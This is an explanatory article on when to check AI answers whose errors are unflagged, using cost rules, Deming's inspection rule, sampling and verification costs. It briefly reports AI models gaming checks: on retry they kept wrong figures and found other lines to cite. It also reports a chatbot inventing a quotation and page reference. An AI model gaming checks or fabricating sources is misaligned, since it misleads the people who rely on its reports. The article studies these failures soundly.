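# Selective checking of AI answers when errors are not flagged

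## Why AI errors arrive without a warning

Selective checking means verifying some of an AI system's answers and accepting the rest. People treat most fairly reliable sources this way, and it saves work as long as they have some idea where the mistakes are likely to be. With language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, this is hard to predict because wrong answers often have the same form and assured tone as right ones.

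Suppose an analyst gives an AI assistant a stack of company reports and asks for 100 figures. The assistant returns a table in which every row has a number, a currency sign and a page reference. Ninety of the numbers are right and ten are wrong. Even if the analyst knows from earlier batches that about one figure in ten will be wrong, nothing in the table gives a reason to suspect one row more than another. The ten are unflagged errors, which are wrong AI outputs with no mark to show that they are more doubtful than the right ones. The consultant John D. Cook writes in *Automation and Validation* that an AI that does correct work 90% of the time could be very valuable, provided there is a way to identify the other 10%.

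Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, ran a stricter version of the analyst's task. Ten small open models, each able to run on a single consumer graphics card, had to find figures in the recent filings of 45 large US companies. Every answer had to include a page number and a word-for-word quote containing the figure, and software checked that the quote was on the page and the figure was in the quote. One question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over the nine months to September 2025. The model answered −2,874 million and quoted a line from page 48. The quote was genuine, but the line has figures in four columns, and the correct one, 3,145, is next to the one the model gave. The answer passed every check, and all ten models made some errors of this kind.

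### Plausible by construction

A language model is a program that takes some text, computes how likely each possible next word (or piece of a word) is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train it on enormous collections of writing, then train it further to give replies that people find helpful. Cook writes in *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost* that the output is therefore "plausible by construction". He says an AI asked for the capital of Illinois might wrongly answer Chicago, but would not answer Seattle. Mistakes tend to be close to the truth and in the right category, where readers are least likely to notice them.

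Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of an AI company, calls AI systems "plausibility engines" in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*. He notes that their makers optimize for things like speed, helpfulness and user satisfaction, none of which is the same as truth.

Arithmetic errors also come without warning. *FinVeriQA* (2026) tested Mistral-7B, an old and small model, on routine financial calculations. It calculated a 9.44% fall in revenue as a 6.83% rise, and a gross margin of 42.63% as 23.93%. Ministral 3 8B, a newer small model, got many more answers right, but whenever it got a change wrong, it had dropped the minus sign, giving 11.30 instead of −11.30, for example. Larger models make far fewer errors like these, but the ones they do make may look no different.

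A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and these probabilities carry some information about uncertainty. But chat products do not normally display them, and the probability that a word comes next is different from the probability that a claim is true.

Many older tools fail obviously. A search for a misspelled name returns no results, a program given a missing file stops with an error message, and a spreadsheet that has to divide by zero fills the cell with an error code. The user learns that something went wrong and roughly where. The contrast with AI is not perfect, since ordinary software also has bugs that quietly produce wrong numbers, and some AI errors do come to light by themselves. Code with an error may not compile, and, as Cook notes, a proof-checking program rejects a faulty formal proof written by an AI. But a proof that passes may still establish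 the wrong thing. Cook once looked into formally verified collision-avoidance software whose guarantee held only for objects flying at exactly constant speed and exactly the same altitude.

The IEEE Computer Society lists "silent failures", in which faulty code runs and looks plausible, among the common risks of AI-written code. Spinellis adds in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that fluent output makes faulty code look more trustworthy than it is.

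Retrying a failed answer can also turn a visible error into one that the checks miss. In one of Nandula's setups, a model whose answer failed a check was told which check it had failed and tried again. Accuracy went up slightly, but the number of wrong answers that passed every check did not fall for any model, and it rose significantly for four. A model could keep its wrong value and find some line in the filing that contained it. Phi-4 retried 177 answers, and 16 of them became wrong answers with valid evidence.

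### Kinds of error

Errors differ in what a person would have to look at to find them, and at least four kinds matter here.

The simplest error is a wrong fact. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tested the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chat products of spring 2026 with questions about office documents. In a valuation exercise, one product used 2025 revenue of $2,949 million where the company's filing gives $2,977 million. The figure is off by only about 1%, so a reader couldn't catch the error by judging whether the number was reasonable for the company. Often the fact is real but belongs somewhere else. Of the 944 wrong values that passed all of Nandula's checks on the first attempt, 57% had the wrong scale or unit (thousands for millions, say), 30% came from another period or column of the right line, and 13% were the wrong item.

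A second kind of error is the invented source. In *They Have the 'Artificial' Part Right…*, a writer for the business magazine Ingram's questioned a chatbot about a city's emergency reserve fund. After a first correction, the chatbot supplied a page number, a section title and an exact quotation giving the balance as $79.4 million. The quotation appears nowhere in the budget document. The chatbot's subsequent apology was as fluent as the invented quotation. Anyone can expose this kind of error, but only by opening the document.

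An answer can also be wrong because of a faulty reasoning step, even when every input is accurate. Shaik and colleagues describe a request for operating cash flow per dollar of "deferred preneed revenue". The product divided by "preneed revenue", a different item with nearly the same name, and so used $16 billion instead of $1.76 billion. The result was too small by a factor of about nine. Both numbers were genuine, so looking them up would not have revealed the error. Because later figures build on earlier ones, a single wrong denominator can make several lines of an answer wrong.

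Users can rarely tell from the final number which kind of error produced it. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on an archive of scanned financial records, sorts failures into misread digits, the wrong volume or edition, the wrong row or period, the wrong method, and figures with no basis in anything the agent had retrieved. *TreasuryQA Bench* could make these distinctions because its grader had the full record of each attempt, while an ordinary user has only the answer.

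Omissions are the fourth kind of error, and the hardest to flag even in principle, because there is no doubtful sentence for a system to highlight or put a percentage beside. In a Yale study reported by Axios, medical students revised their notes with the help of AI drafts, which often left out important details, including how long a patient's symptoms had lasted.

A form with fixed fields helps a little because an empty field is visible, but readers can easily mistake it for a finding that the source gives no value. One product in the Microsoft test entered "N/A" for prior-year values that the source document clearly stated. *Who Fails Where?*, a 2026 comparison of a language model with a human on ultrasound reports, found that the model filled 92.7% of numeric fields correctly. It attributes the errors in numeric and date fields mainly to omissions and to values that did not fit the required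 format.

Research on debt covenants, the conditions that lenders attach to loans, gives an idea of how often "none found" is wrong. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) had four AI systems look for covenant thresholds in company filings. Among filings where all four agreed that there was no threshold, an estimated 5% did state one, or about 1% on a narrower definition of what counts. These estimates rely on other language models that reread the filings and can also make mistakes. *From Prompt to Variable* (2026) gives the raw count from the sample, 16 out of 220 filings, and traces all 16 misses to a rule that the four systems shared. A user of that data would have seen four matching blanks and taken them as confirmation that the filing had no threshold.

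### Why a general notice does not help

Chat products usually carry a small-print warning that the system can make mistakes. The warning is true, and it may correct someone who thought the system infallible, but it doesn't help the analyst decide which rows to check first. Any suspicion it raises about row 14 applies equally to the other 99 rows, so an error in the table remains unflagged.

Lawyers have run into the same difficulty with rules on labelling AI-assisted work. Joe Patrice, senior editor of the website Above the Law, expects AI to become part of nearly all the software that lawyers use. He says in Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) that lawyers who complied diligently would then have to label everything, "at which point it kind of becomes a useless endeavor."

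A warning that names a particular weakness is better. Scientific American describes a Boston University experiment in which researchers told students that ChatGPT tends to summarize academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. Students warned about summaries were significantly more likely to verify them, but the warning about mathematics had no significant effect on the mathematics problems. The results are mixed, but the idea behind such warnings is sound because error rates differ between types of task. Nandula's models correctly answered 79% of questions about current-period figures in the main financial statements and 41% of questions about numbers in running prose. An analyst who knew that would have a reason to check the prose figures first, but would still have to guess which of them were wrong.

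### The worker's position

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, writes that workers checking AI output have to decide what to check and how without knowing whether an error exists, where it might be or what form it might take. She compares the job to supervising a very fast and polished intern who delivers good and bad work "in the same confident voice". Her article, written for The Conversation in November 2026, appears in full as the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026).

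Each of those unknowns adds work. Because the analyst does not know whether an error exists, finding none in 20 rows settles little about the other 80. Because they do not know where an error might be, they cannot safely skip any row. They also do not know what form it might take, and a check suited to one kind of error can miss another. Matching quotes against the page exposes an invented quotation but misses a figure from the wrong column, and neither that check nor a recalculation will reveal a figure the assistant never extracted. Feigh also observes that people generally know when something they are creating is finished, but that it is much less obvious when to stop verifying.

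The worker is still responsible for the result. Feigh traces this part of the problem to *Cognitive Technologies*, a 1985 article by David Woods, then at a Westinghouse research center. Woods imagined a computer consultant whose solutions are usually correct. The user supplies data, receives a solution, and can accept or override it. The user remains responsible for the outcome and is supposed to filter out bad solutions, but gets little help in doing so. Woods saw a danger of what he called a double bind. Some users would always reject the machine's output, perhaps by finding grounds to call it unreliable. Others would in effect hand over the decision, because the consequences of wrongly overriding the machine could be too serious for them.

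Woods considered whether users could work out their own solution and compare it with the machine's, but that means doing the task anyway. He also quoted a complaint from chip design about a program that would lay out a circuit but leave five wires unconnected. The engineer didn't know why the program had placed things as it did, and so had to rethink the whole problem. The engineer could at least see the five unconnected wires, whereas an unflagged error is more like a layout in which every wire is connected but five go to the wrong place.

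But missing information is only part of Woods's double bind. A user who faces punishment for overriding the machine may accept an answer even when it is marked as doubtful, and no change to the display would fix that.

The Columbia Journalism Review reports that writers at the newspaper chain McClatchy now have to check machine-written copy against their own reporting materials for inaccuracies they would never have introduced themselves. According to the magazine, reviewers missed a mistake in one article. McClatchy responded that its journalists had reviewed the article before publication and confirmed it was factual, and that an editor later changed a line because its attribution was unclear.

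### Four quantities

Cook charts tasks by two of the factors that determine whether checking is worthwhile: how serious an error would be and how much effort validation takes. Image generation is low on both, since a bad image usually does little harm and can be judged at a glance. Code can fall anywhere on the chart, depending on who asks for it and what it will run. The tasks to avoid are those where errors are serious and checking takes a lot of effort.

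In the analyst's case, the cost of validation is the checking cost (c), the time or money needed to check one output by opening the report, finding the page, reading the column headings and comparing. The cost of an error is the loss (L) from accepting and using one wrong output, which could be a moment's embarrassment in an internal note or a great deal of money in a published valuation.

The direct cost (D) is the time or money needed to do the task for one item without AI, which in the example means finding one figure by hand. It is also the cost of redoing a wrong output. D matters because a check that takes as long as the task saves nothing. The error rate (p) is the share of outputs in a batch that are wrong, 10% in the example. As long as the errors are unflagged and the analyst knows nothing else about the rows, 10% is also the best available estimate of the chance that any given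 row is wrong, including the ten that are.

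## The argument for checking every answer, checking none, or doing the task directly

In *The Deep Research problem* (February 2025), the technology analyst Benedict Evans checked the figures for Japan in a sample table on OpenAI's product page for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. The tool had produced the table, which gave iPhones 69% of the Japanese smartphone market and Android phones 31%. One of the two cited sources had not shown that figure for over a year. The other led back to a research firm that had iPhones at 36% and Android phones at 63%, while a Japanese regulator's survey had them at 47% and 53%. If he had to check every number, Evans wrote, "I might as well do it myself anyway."

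The same reasoning applies to the analyst with 100 figures from company reports. It has three premises:

1. Some of the answers are wrong.
2. The user cannot tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.
3. Every check costs the same, and every missed error does the same harm.

If all three hold, no row is a better candidate for checking than any other, so either every check is worth the effort or none is. The remaining option is to do the task without the AI. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes much the same position in law, where a lawyer who cannot test an AI tool must "either verify everything or assume significant risk".

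### The cost rule

Suppose for now that a check always catches an error and that the user's own work is always right. An answer accepted unchecked costs pL on average, which is the chance that it is wrong times the loss if it is. A checked answer costs c for certain, plus the direct cost D of redoing it in the share p of cases where it turns out to be wrong. Checking is therefore cheaper when

c + pD < pL, or equivalently p(L − D) > c.

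Catching an error and redoing the answer, instead of suffering the loss later, saves the user L − D. Checking is worthwhile only if this saving, multiplied by the chance of an error, exceeds the cost of checking.

Suppose one figure in ten is wrong, finding a figure by hand takes 10 minutes, checking one takes 6, and correcting a wrong figure that goes undetected takes 120. Each unchecked row then takes an average of 12 minutes, and each checked row takes 7. The table gives the total minutes for 100 rows, first with these values and then with one of them changed.

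| | Check none | Check a random half | Check all | Do it directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 10%, D = 10, c = 6, L = 120 | 1,200 | 950 | **700** | 1,000 |
| Slower checks (c = 9.5) | 1,200 | 1,125 | 1,050 | **1,000** |
| Fewer errors (p = 5%) | **600** | 625 | 650 | 1,000 |
| Lower stakes (L = 50) | **500** | 600 | 700 | 1,000 |

The total time for checking a random half is always the average of the totals for checking none and checking all, so it is never the least. Checking half may still be worthwhile if time runs out. In the first case, an analyst who has to stop after 50 rows has saved 250 minutes, but the other 50 rows are equally worth checking for the same reason.

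When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the policy with the lowest total in minutes changes from checking everything to checking nothing. The total falls by 100 minutes, but five wrong figures now reach the reader, where previously none did.

Evans argued that a model that got 91% of the table right instead of 85% would not help him, because he could not trust a table with any mistakes in it. With the example's numbers he is nearly right about that range, since the improvement reduces the time for checking everything only from 750 minutes to 690. He went too far in adding that only a model with no errors would change matters, because the analyst can reasonably stop checking once the error rate is below the break-even rate of c/(L − D), or about 5.5% here.

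### When direct work is cheaper

Checking everything beats direct work when c + pD < D, or c < (1 − p)D. The AI saves the user direct work only on the answers it gets right, a share 1 − p of the total, but the user has to check every answer. In the example, a check must take less than nine minutes for checking everything to beat direct work. At 9.5 minutes, checking an answer is still better than leaving it unchecked, but the analyst does better to find all 100 figures by hand. With six-minute checks, direct work is better only if the AI gets more than 40% of the figures wrong.

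The software developer Glyph (2025) reaches the same limit in *The Futzing Fraction*, but assumes that the user responds to a wrong answer by prompting again instead of redoing the task by hand. If every attempt has the same chance P of succeeding, the user needs 1/P attempts on average, so the tool saves time when the time per attempt divided by P is less than the time the task takes unaided. If checking is the only part of an attempt that takes time, and P is 1 − p, this condition is again c < (1 − p)D.

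Glyph also counts the time spent writing the prompt and waiting, which the analyst's example leaves out. A task might take 45 minutes to do directly, while each AI attempt takes five minutes of prompting, one of waiting and five of checking. Using the AI then takes 49% as long as doing the task directly if half the attempts succeed, 98% if a quarter do, and 122% if a fifth do.

Evans's conclusion therefore depends on a check taking nearly as much work as the task. That was plausible for the Japanese figure, which he had to track down on a website that pushes visitors to register or pay. He also acknowledged that an expert asked for a 20-page report could finish it, including fixing the mistakes, in a couple of hours instead of a couple of days. Presumably an expert notices many of the mistakes without looking anything up, which makes c small.

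Lawyers disagree about how much of AI's benefit remains after its output is checked. *The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that the more efficient AI makes a lawyer, the more the lawyer needs to verify its output, so the net value is often negligible. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) replies that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and partners' drafts, and that editing a draft is faster than writing one. It also objects that Yuvaraj has no data showing that cases found by AI take longer to verify than others. Neither article measures how much work a check takes.

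The reply also points out that people make mistakes, which changes the arithmetic. Suppose the analyst gets 2% of figures wrong when working by hand. Each figure then takes 10 minutes of work and adds an expected 2.4 minutes of harm, so the total for doing the whole batch directly rises from 1,000 minutes to 1,240. Checking everything comes to 1,074 minutes even with 9.5-minute checks, so a small human error rate is enough to reverse the narrow advantage of direct work. This comparison favors checking, since it assumes that an analyst who makes mistakes in finding figures never misses one when checking.

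### Deming's rule for factory inspection

Long before AI, manufacturers faced a version of this problem when they had to decide whether to inspect incoming parts, some of which were defective. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the all-or-none rule that the statistician W. Edwards Deming gave in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*. Let k₁ be the cost of inspecting one part and k₂ the cost of taking apart and repairing a finished product because a bad part went into it. The cheapest policy is to inspect nothing if the share of defective parts is below k₁/k₂ and everything if it is above.

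This is the analyst's rule in different symbols. The factory has to replace a bad part whether it finds the defect early or late, so the replacement cost cancels out. That leaves the extra cost of finding out late, which is k₂ for the factory and L − D for the analyst.

One of Deming's examples is a television maker that paid 30 cents to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one. The break-even defect rate was 1%, and the actual rate was 0.015%. The company tested every circuit anyway, wasting almost 30 cents per circuit, or nearly $18 on a television with 60 circuits. In a department store, a check cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500. The break-even error rate was 0.05%, and one transaction in a thousand was wrong, so checking them all was cheapest.

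Deming assumed that a bad part always makes the finished product fail its final test, so the factory eventually discovers every defect. A wrong figure in the analyst's valuation may never be discovered, or may be discovered in front of a client. The analyst can also do the work without the AI, whereas the factory cannot decide to make the parts itself.

In 1994 the statisticians Vander Wiel and Vardeman showed that the all-or-none result holds much more generally under two conditions. First, the items must be independent and identically distributed, so each has the same chance of being defective and inspecting one gives no information about the others. Second, the total cost must be the sum of the costs for each item, calculated the same way for every item. The result covers a wide class of inspection plans and holds even if inspectors make mistakes, as long as those mistakes are independent.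 Plans that adapt during inspection have no advantage under these conditions, because earlier findings do not change the odds that the next item is defective.

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models several AI workers voting on an answer, where the margin of the vote gives some indication of how much a check would help. When all checks require the same resources, moving one from a case with a lower expected gain to a case with a higher one reduces errors. If every case has the same expected gain, moving checks has no benefit.

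An objection that changes p, c or L for the whole batch can only change which of the three policies is best. To refute the argument, an objection must give a reason to treat one answer differently from another, or show that the total effort and losses are not the sum of those for each answer.

### Answers that matter more than others

Missed errors often do unequal harm, contrary to the argument's premise, and the user usually knows this. Suppose 20 of the analyst's figures feed directly into a valuation, where a missed error loses 500 minutes, and the other 80 are background, where it loses 25. The average loss is still 120 minutes, and the error rate is still 10% in both groups. Checking everything takes 700 minutes, as before. Checking only the 20 important figures brings the expected total to 340 minutes, with 140 spent checking and 200 lost to errors in the other 80.

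So the argument fails for this batch, even though the analyst doesn't know where the errors are. The rule p(L − D) > c still works, but the analyst has to apply it to each group separately. The same is true if some checks are much quicker than others, for example because only some rows have page references.

This kind of selection saves work only because the analyst knows which errors are acceptable. Twenty checks will find two wrong figures on average, the same as twenty random checks would, and about eight wrong background figures will remain.

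### Errors that come in clusters

Error rates can also differ between groups of answers. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four AI models on six kinds of document work that regulated financial firms do every day. The models extracted fixed fields from fund documents without error, but were right only about 80% of the time when reconciling a closing balance with a list of transactions. One model scored 93% overall but 32% on reconciliation. The documents for both tasks were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so the perfect score on extraction may not hold for real documents. But with the example's costs, a user who knew these rates would check every reconciliation and none of the extracted fields.

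That is a coarse form of selective checking. The original argument applies again within the reconciliations, because the user still can't tell which fifth of them are wrong.

Clusters can help even if the user doesn't know in advance where they are. Suppose the analyst's 100 figures come from ten reports, ten from each, and the assistant misreads the units throughout one report, so p is still 10%. If the analyst knows that errors affect whole reports, checking one figure from each is enough. The ten checks take 60 minutes and redoing the ten figures from the bad report takes 100, for a total of 160 minutes instead of 700.

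Real errors are rarely so tidy, but many share a cause. Scale errors like those in Nandula's test are an example, since a model that has mistaken thousands for millions in one cell of a table may well have done the same in the next. Someone who traced one of the missed debt-covenant thresholds to the rule behind it would have known what to look for in the other filings.

Manufacturers treat a defect from a good supplier this way. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, describes a supplier with three defective parts per million. A single bad part in today's delivery is strong evidence that something has changed at the supplier, and Baudin recommends inspecting everything until the problem is solved.

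The argument requires errors to be independent, so it fails where they cluster. How much work this saves depends on whether the user can recognize the cause from one example. A misread digit in row 14, for instance, gives the user no reason to suspect row 15.

### What a sample can settle

The rule depends on p, which the analyst may not know. Checking a random sample of rows gives an estimate, but a small sample gives an imprecise one. If 2 of 20 rows contain errors, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 1% to 32%. Finding no errors in 20 rows would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 14%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below the example's break-even rate of 5.5%, the analyst would need 54 consecutive checks without an error.

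As a rule of thumb, the number of clean checks needed before stopping is three divided by the break-even error rate. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies this to AI drafts in which a missed error loses the user ten hours. The break-even rate there is about 0.85%, so a user would have to check 352 drafts without finding an error before it made sense to stop. A single batch of 100 figures is too small for this, but a firm that runs the same task every week could spread the checks over years.

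By checking a sample of answers, the user can estimate the error rate and choose among the three policies. But even a perfect estimate doesn't show which unchecked answers are wrong, so the argument still holds when the error rate is stable.

*From Process to Evidence* notes that Opinion 512, ethics guidance from the American Bar Association, allows lawyers to verify less when earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool's results. But a tool that does well on one legal task may fail on another that looks similar, and AI models change continuously, sometimes under the same version name.

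Deming's rule has the same weakness. It assumes a stable supplier, and as SPC for Excel warns, "no inspection" still means inspecting enough parts to know that the supplier's process has not changed. Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems at a manufacturer, analyzed several factory cases and found that practice followed Deming's criterion. The aim was to improve each process until inspection could stop, but in several cases it had not stopped after a long time, and full inspection seemed likely to continue indefinitely.

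A sample is far more useful when batches differ, which is the argument for acceptance sampling. An inspector tests a few items to decide whether to accept or reject the whole batch, not to estimate its quality. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* describes the method as a middle road between no inspection and full inspection. It traces the method's early use to the testing of bullets in World War II, when testing every bullet would have left none to ship.

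Suppose half of the analyst's batches have no errors and the other half have 20%, and the analyst can't tell which are which without checking. The average error rate is still 10%. The analyst checks ten rows, accepts the batch if they are all right, and otherwise checks the remaining 90. This comes to about 507 minutes per batch on average, compared with 700 for checking everything, even though the analyst accepts one bad batch in nine. The saving is possible because the first ten rows are evidence about the others. If every batch had an error rate of exactly 10%, the first ten rows would give no information about the rest, and the best choice would again be to check every row or none.

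### When one error spoils the whole report

Evans complained that mistakes anywhere in the table made him distrust all of it. Clients can react the same way. Yuvaraj's own summary of the argument, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (University of Auckland, 2025), mentions a report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. The report contained mistakes allegedly generated by AI, and Deloitte had to refund part of its fee.

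Suppose that a single wrong figure makes the analyst's report worthless and loses 1,200 minutes. The time lost no longer adds up row by row, so one of Vander Wiel and Vardeman's conditions fails, but the case for checking all or none becomes stronger. Checking half the rows leaves a 0.5% chance that the report is free of errors. The analyst has spent 350 minutes on checks and corrections and will almost certainly lose the 1,200 as well, for an expected total of 1,544 minutes, which is worse than not checking at all. Even after 90 checks, the chance of an error-free report is only 35%, so most of the benefit comes from the last few rows.

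The argument fails in the opposite case, where users can tolerate a few errors but not many. These users have good reason to check only part of the output. Ahuja set a tolerance of 1% of all answers and reported that a tool that states no confidence "requires review of 100% of its output". This follows from the procedure used, which accepts answers above some level of stated confidence and so could not accept any from such a tool. The tools got 3.8% of answers wrong on average, so checking a random 74% of the answers would have reduced the expected share of remaining errors to 1%.

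Tasks with several steps are another exception, because an early mistake can ruin the later steps that depend on it, and one check of the current state may reveal an error from any step since the last check. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) calculates when a user should interrupt an AI agent to confirm its work. When each step has a 70% chance or less of being right, the best schedule has a check at nearly every step. When steps are more reliable, the user should let the agent do several between checks.

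### Low stakes, and whose stakes they are

If the example's other values stay the same, checking nothing is the right policy when the loss from an error is below 70 minutes. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist quoted by Simon Willison (2025), points to the many uses of AI where errors don't matter, such as suggesting or critiquing ideas. Evans similarly thought the best uses were those where the error rate doesn't matter or where errors are easy to see. The argument already covers low-stakes uses, since checking none is one of its three outcomes.

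The loss is often the hardest of the four quantities to estimate. Baudin calls Deming's formula "logically unimpeachable" but notes that the cost of accepting a defective part is mostly damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to express as a number. Lijo calculates the loss at which the decision changes and lets readers judge whether their own loss is above or below it. The analyst needs to know only whether the loss from a wrong figure is more than 70 minutes, not whether it is 120 or 300.

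Whether answers get checked also depends on who bears the loss from errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI unchecked, or hand it over and verify the result. The worker weighs their own gains and losses, which differ from the employer's. If an error does the employer great harm and the worker little, a rational worker will accept AI output that the employer would want checked. The worker's payoff changes in a straight line with the share of work handed over, like the cost of checking none, half or all of the rows, so a tiny difference in ability can move a worker abruptly from one policy to another.

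Penalties can bring the two sets of costs closer together. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that attorneys check AI-written briefs because courts have made failing to check more expensive. Axios reports research finding that service workers, by contrast, neglected to check AI content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

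### Quick checks and thorough ones

So far every check has taken the same amount of time, but people can glance at an answer or study it. In Lijo's model, the chance of finding an error rises with the time spent looking, steeply at first and then more slowly. If finding an existing error takes κ minutes on average, the user should spend κ ln(p/p†) minutes on each output, where p† is the break-even rate κ/(L − D). With κ at 5 minutes, D at 10 and L at 600, that is about 12 minutes per output when 10% of outputs are wrong, and less than one minute when 1% are.

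This narrows the argument but does not refute it. The user can check outputs partially instead of fully or not at all, but has no reason to favor one output over another, so every output still gets the same amount of attention.

Lijo tested the theory on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short briefs containing nine figures from company filings. Each brief had one planted error or none. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error. When told the true error rate, the reviewer looked up either nothing or everything in 96% of cases, and it switched from nothing to everything between error rates of 2% and 5%. This is weak evidence about people, since the model was following arithmetic set out in its prompt.

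The reviewer's performance also depended on the error rate it was given. In one condition, Lijo told it that 3% of briefs had errors when the true figure was 30%. It made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

In a separate condition, Lijo limited the reviewer to a single lookup. It found the planted error 32% of the time, about twice as often as a random lookup would have. Some of the errors evidently left clues, such as a figure that appeared twice because it belonged to another company. The reviewer therefore had a slight idea of where to look, but didn't use it because it habitually checked everything or nothing. The loss was small. By Lijo's rough estimate, one well-chosen lookup would have beaten both extremes by about four minutes per brief when 5% of briefs had an error.

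## What checking costs compared with doing the task

Evans's case for doing the work himself depends on checking taking nearly as long as doing the task, so that the ratio of the two times, c/D, is close to 1. The analyst takes six minutes to check a figure that would take ten minutes to produce. That ratio is 0.6, below the break-even ratio of 1 − p, which is 0.9 for the analyst.

The table ranks some kinds of AI output roughly by this ratio. The order is based on the work each check involves, not on measured times.

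| AI output | What a person does to check it | Checking cost relative to direct cost |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to a mathematical conjecture | Puts in the values and calculates | Almost nothing |
| Long computer-checked proof | Reads the definitions and the final statement | Almost nothing |
| Short program with good tests | Runs the tests and reads the code | Low |
| Figure with a page reference | Opens the page and reads the row and column | Moderate |
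| Legal argument with cited cases | Reads the cases and looks for contrary ones | High |
| Summary of a long document | Reads the document | Close to 1 |
| Finding that a contract has no termination clause | Searches the whole contract again | About 1 |

### Answers that are hard to find and easy to confirm

The Jacobian conjecture was a famous open problem about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how much the map stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample he had found with the company's Fable model. He announced it in a casual post on X, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the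 jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

To confirm the result, a reader first calculates the determinant, which is −2 everywhere. The reader then evaluates the map at three points: (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). Each gives (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three places. A reader can do part of the calculation by hand. For example, the map's third formula is 2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃, which at the second point gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

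The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls this "an extremely quick verification". Finding the map was much harder. The determinant of a map of this degree could have 1,329 non-constant coefficients, all of which had to vanish, while a polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to succeed. But the check takes the same time however long the search took, and the reader doesn't have to trust Fable or know how it found the map.

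A proof that the conjecture was true would probably have taken far longer to check, because a specialist would have had to follow every step. Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle, which are programs that accept a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic, take over most of that work. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used Isabelle to confirm Alpöge's map. Their entry is dated the day of his announcement, and they note that Lean versions appeared the same day.

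With a computer-checked proof, a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, and that the proof doesn't rest on extra assumptions. This takes about as long for a proof of a million lines as for one of ten lines, so the time spent checking shrinks relative to the time spent proving as proofs get longer. The check requires care, as Cook's collision-avoidance example showed. Definitions that an AI wrote for the particular proof are riskier than standard ones from a shared library, which many people have already read.

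*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes the same division of labor for law. A language model would write legal arguments in a formal language, and a program would reject any that failed its checks. The model could then be unreliable as long as the checking program was reliable. However, most statements that mathematicians try to settle can be proved or disproved, while a legal question may depend on what counts as "reasonable" notice. Someone has to decide that before the program can run, and someone has to check that the formal version matches the statute and the facts. This work may take as long as ordinary legal analysis.

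### What makes a check expensive

Suppose a manager wants a summary of a report that takes three hours to read and another half hour to summarize. An AI produces a summary with 12 statements, each with a page number. Looking up all 12 at three minutes each takes 36 minutes, or 17% of the three and a half hours the manager would need without the AI. That would catch a wrong statement but not an important omission. To rule out omissions, the manager has to read the whole report, which takes 86% of the three and a half hours even before comparing it with the summary. The AI can then save at most the half hour of writing.

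The ratio therefore depends on which errors the user needs to rule out. A manager who wants only a rough idea of the report can accept some omissions, but a lawyer looking for a clause that could prevent a deal can't. Checking a judgment has the same difficulty as checking a summary. A teacher who wants to know whether an AI graded an essay fairly has to read the essay and form an opinion of it, which is most of the work of grading.

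*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) defines the cost of verification as the verifier's wage multiplied by the delay before the outcome is known, divided by the verifier's experience. That delay may be milliseconds for a compiler reporting an error, or years for an investor learning whether a startup was worth backing. The formula covers more than working time because it includes the period when the verifier is responsible for an error that nobody has found yet.

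Experienced people check faster but charge more. An expert who checks five times as fast as a novice but charges six times as much per hour costs 20% more per check. Experts also do the task itself faster, so the cost of checking relative to doing the task may be no lower for them than for novices. For example, someone who can check a paragraph in two minutes might have been able to write it in three.

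How hard an answer is to check also depends on where the user is. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. They point out that expensive mobile data, unreliable connections, paywalls and a shortage of local reference sources all make answers slower and harder to verify. Among users who had met unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified AI output, compared with 80.8% of the others. The survey asked whether people checked and how many sources they used, but not how long checking took. The results suggest that some of the people with the most reason to check also find it hardest.

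### The dispute over legal work

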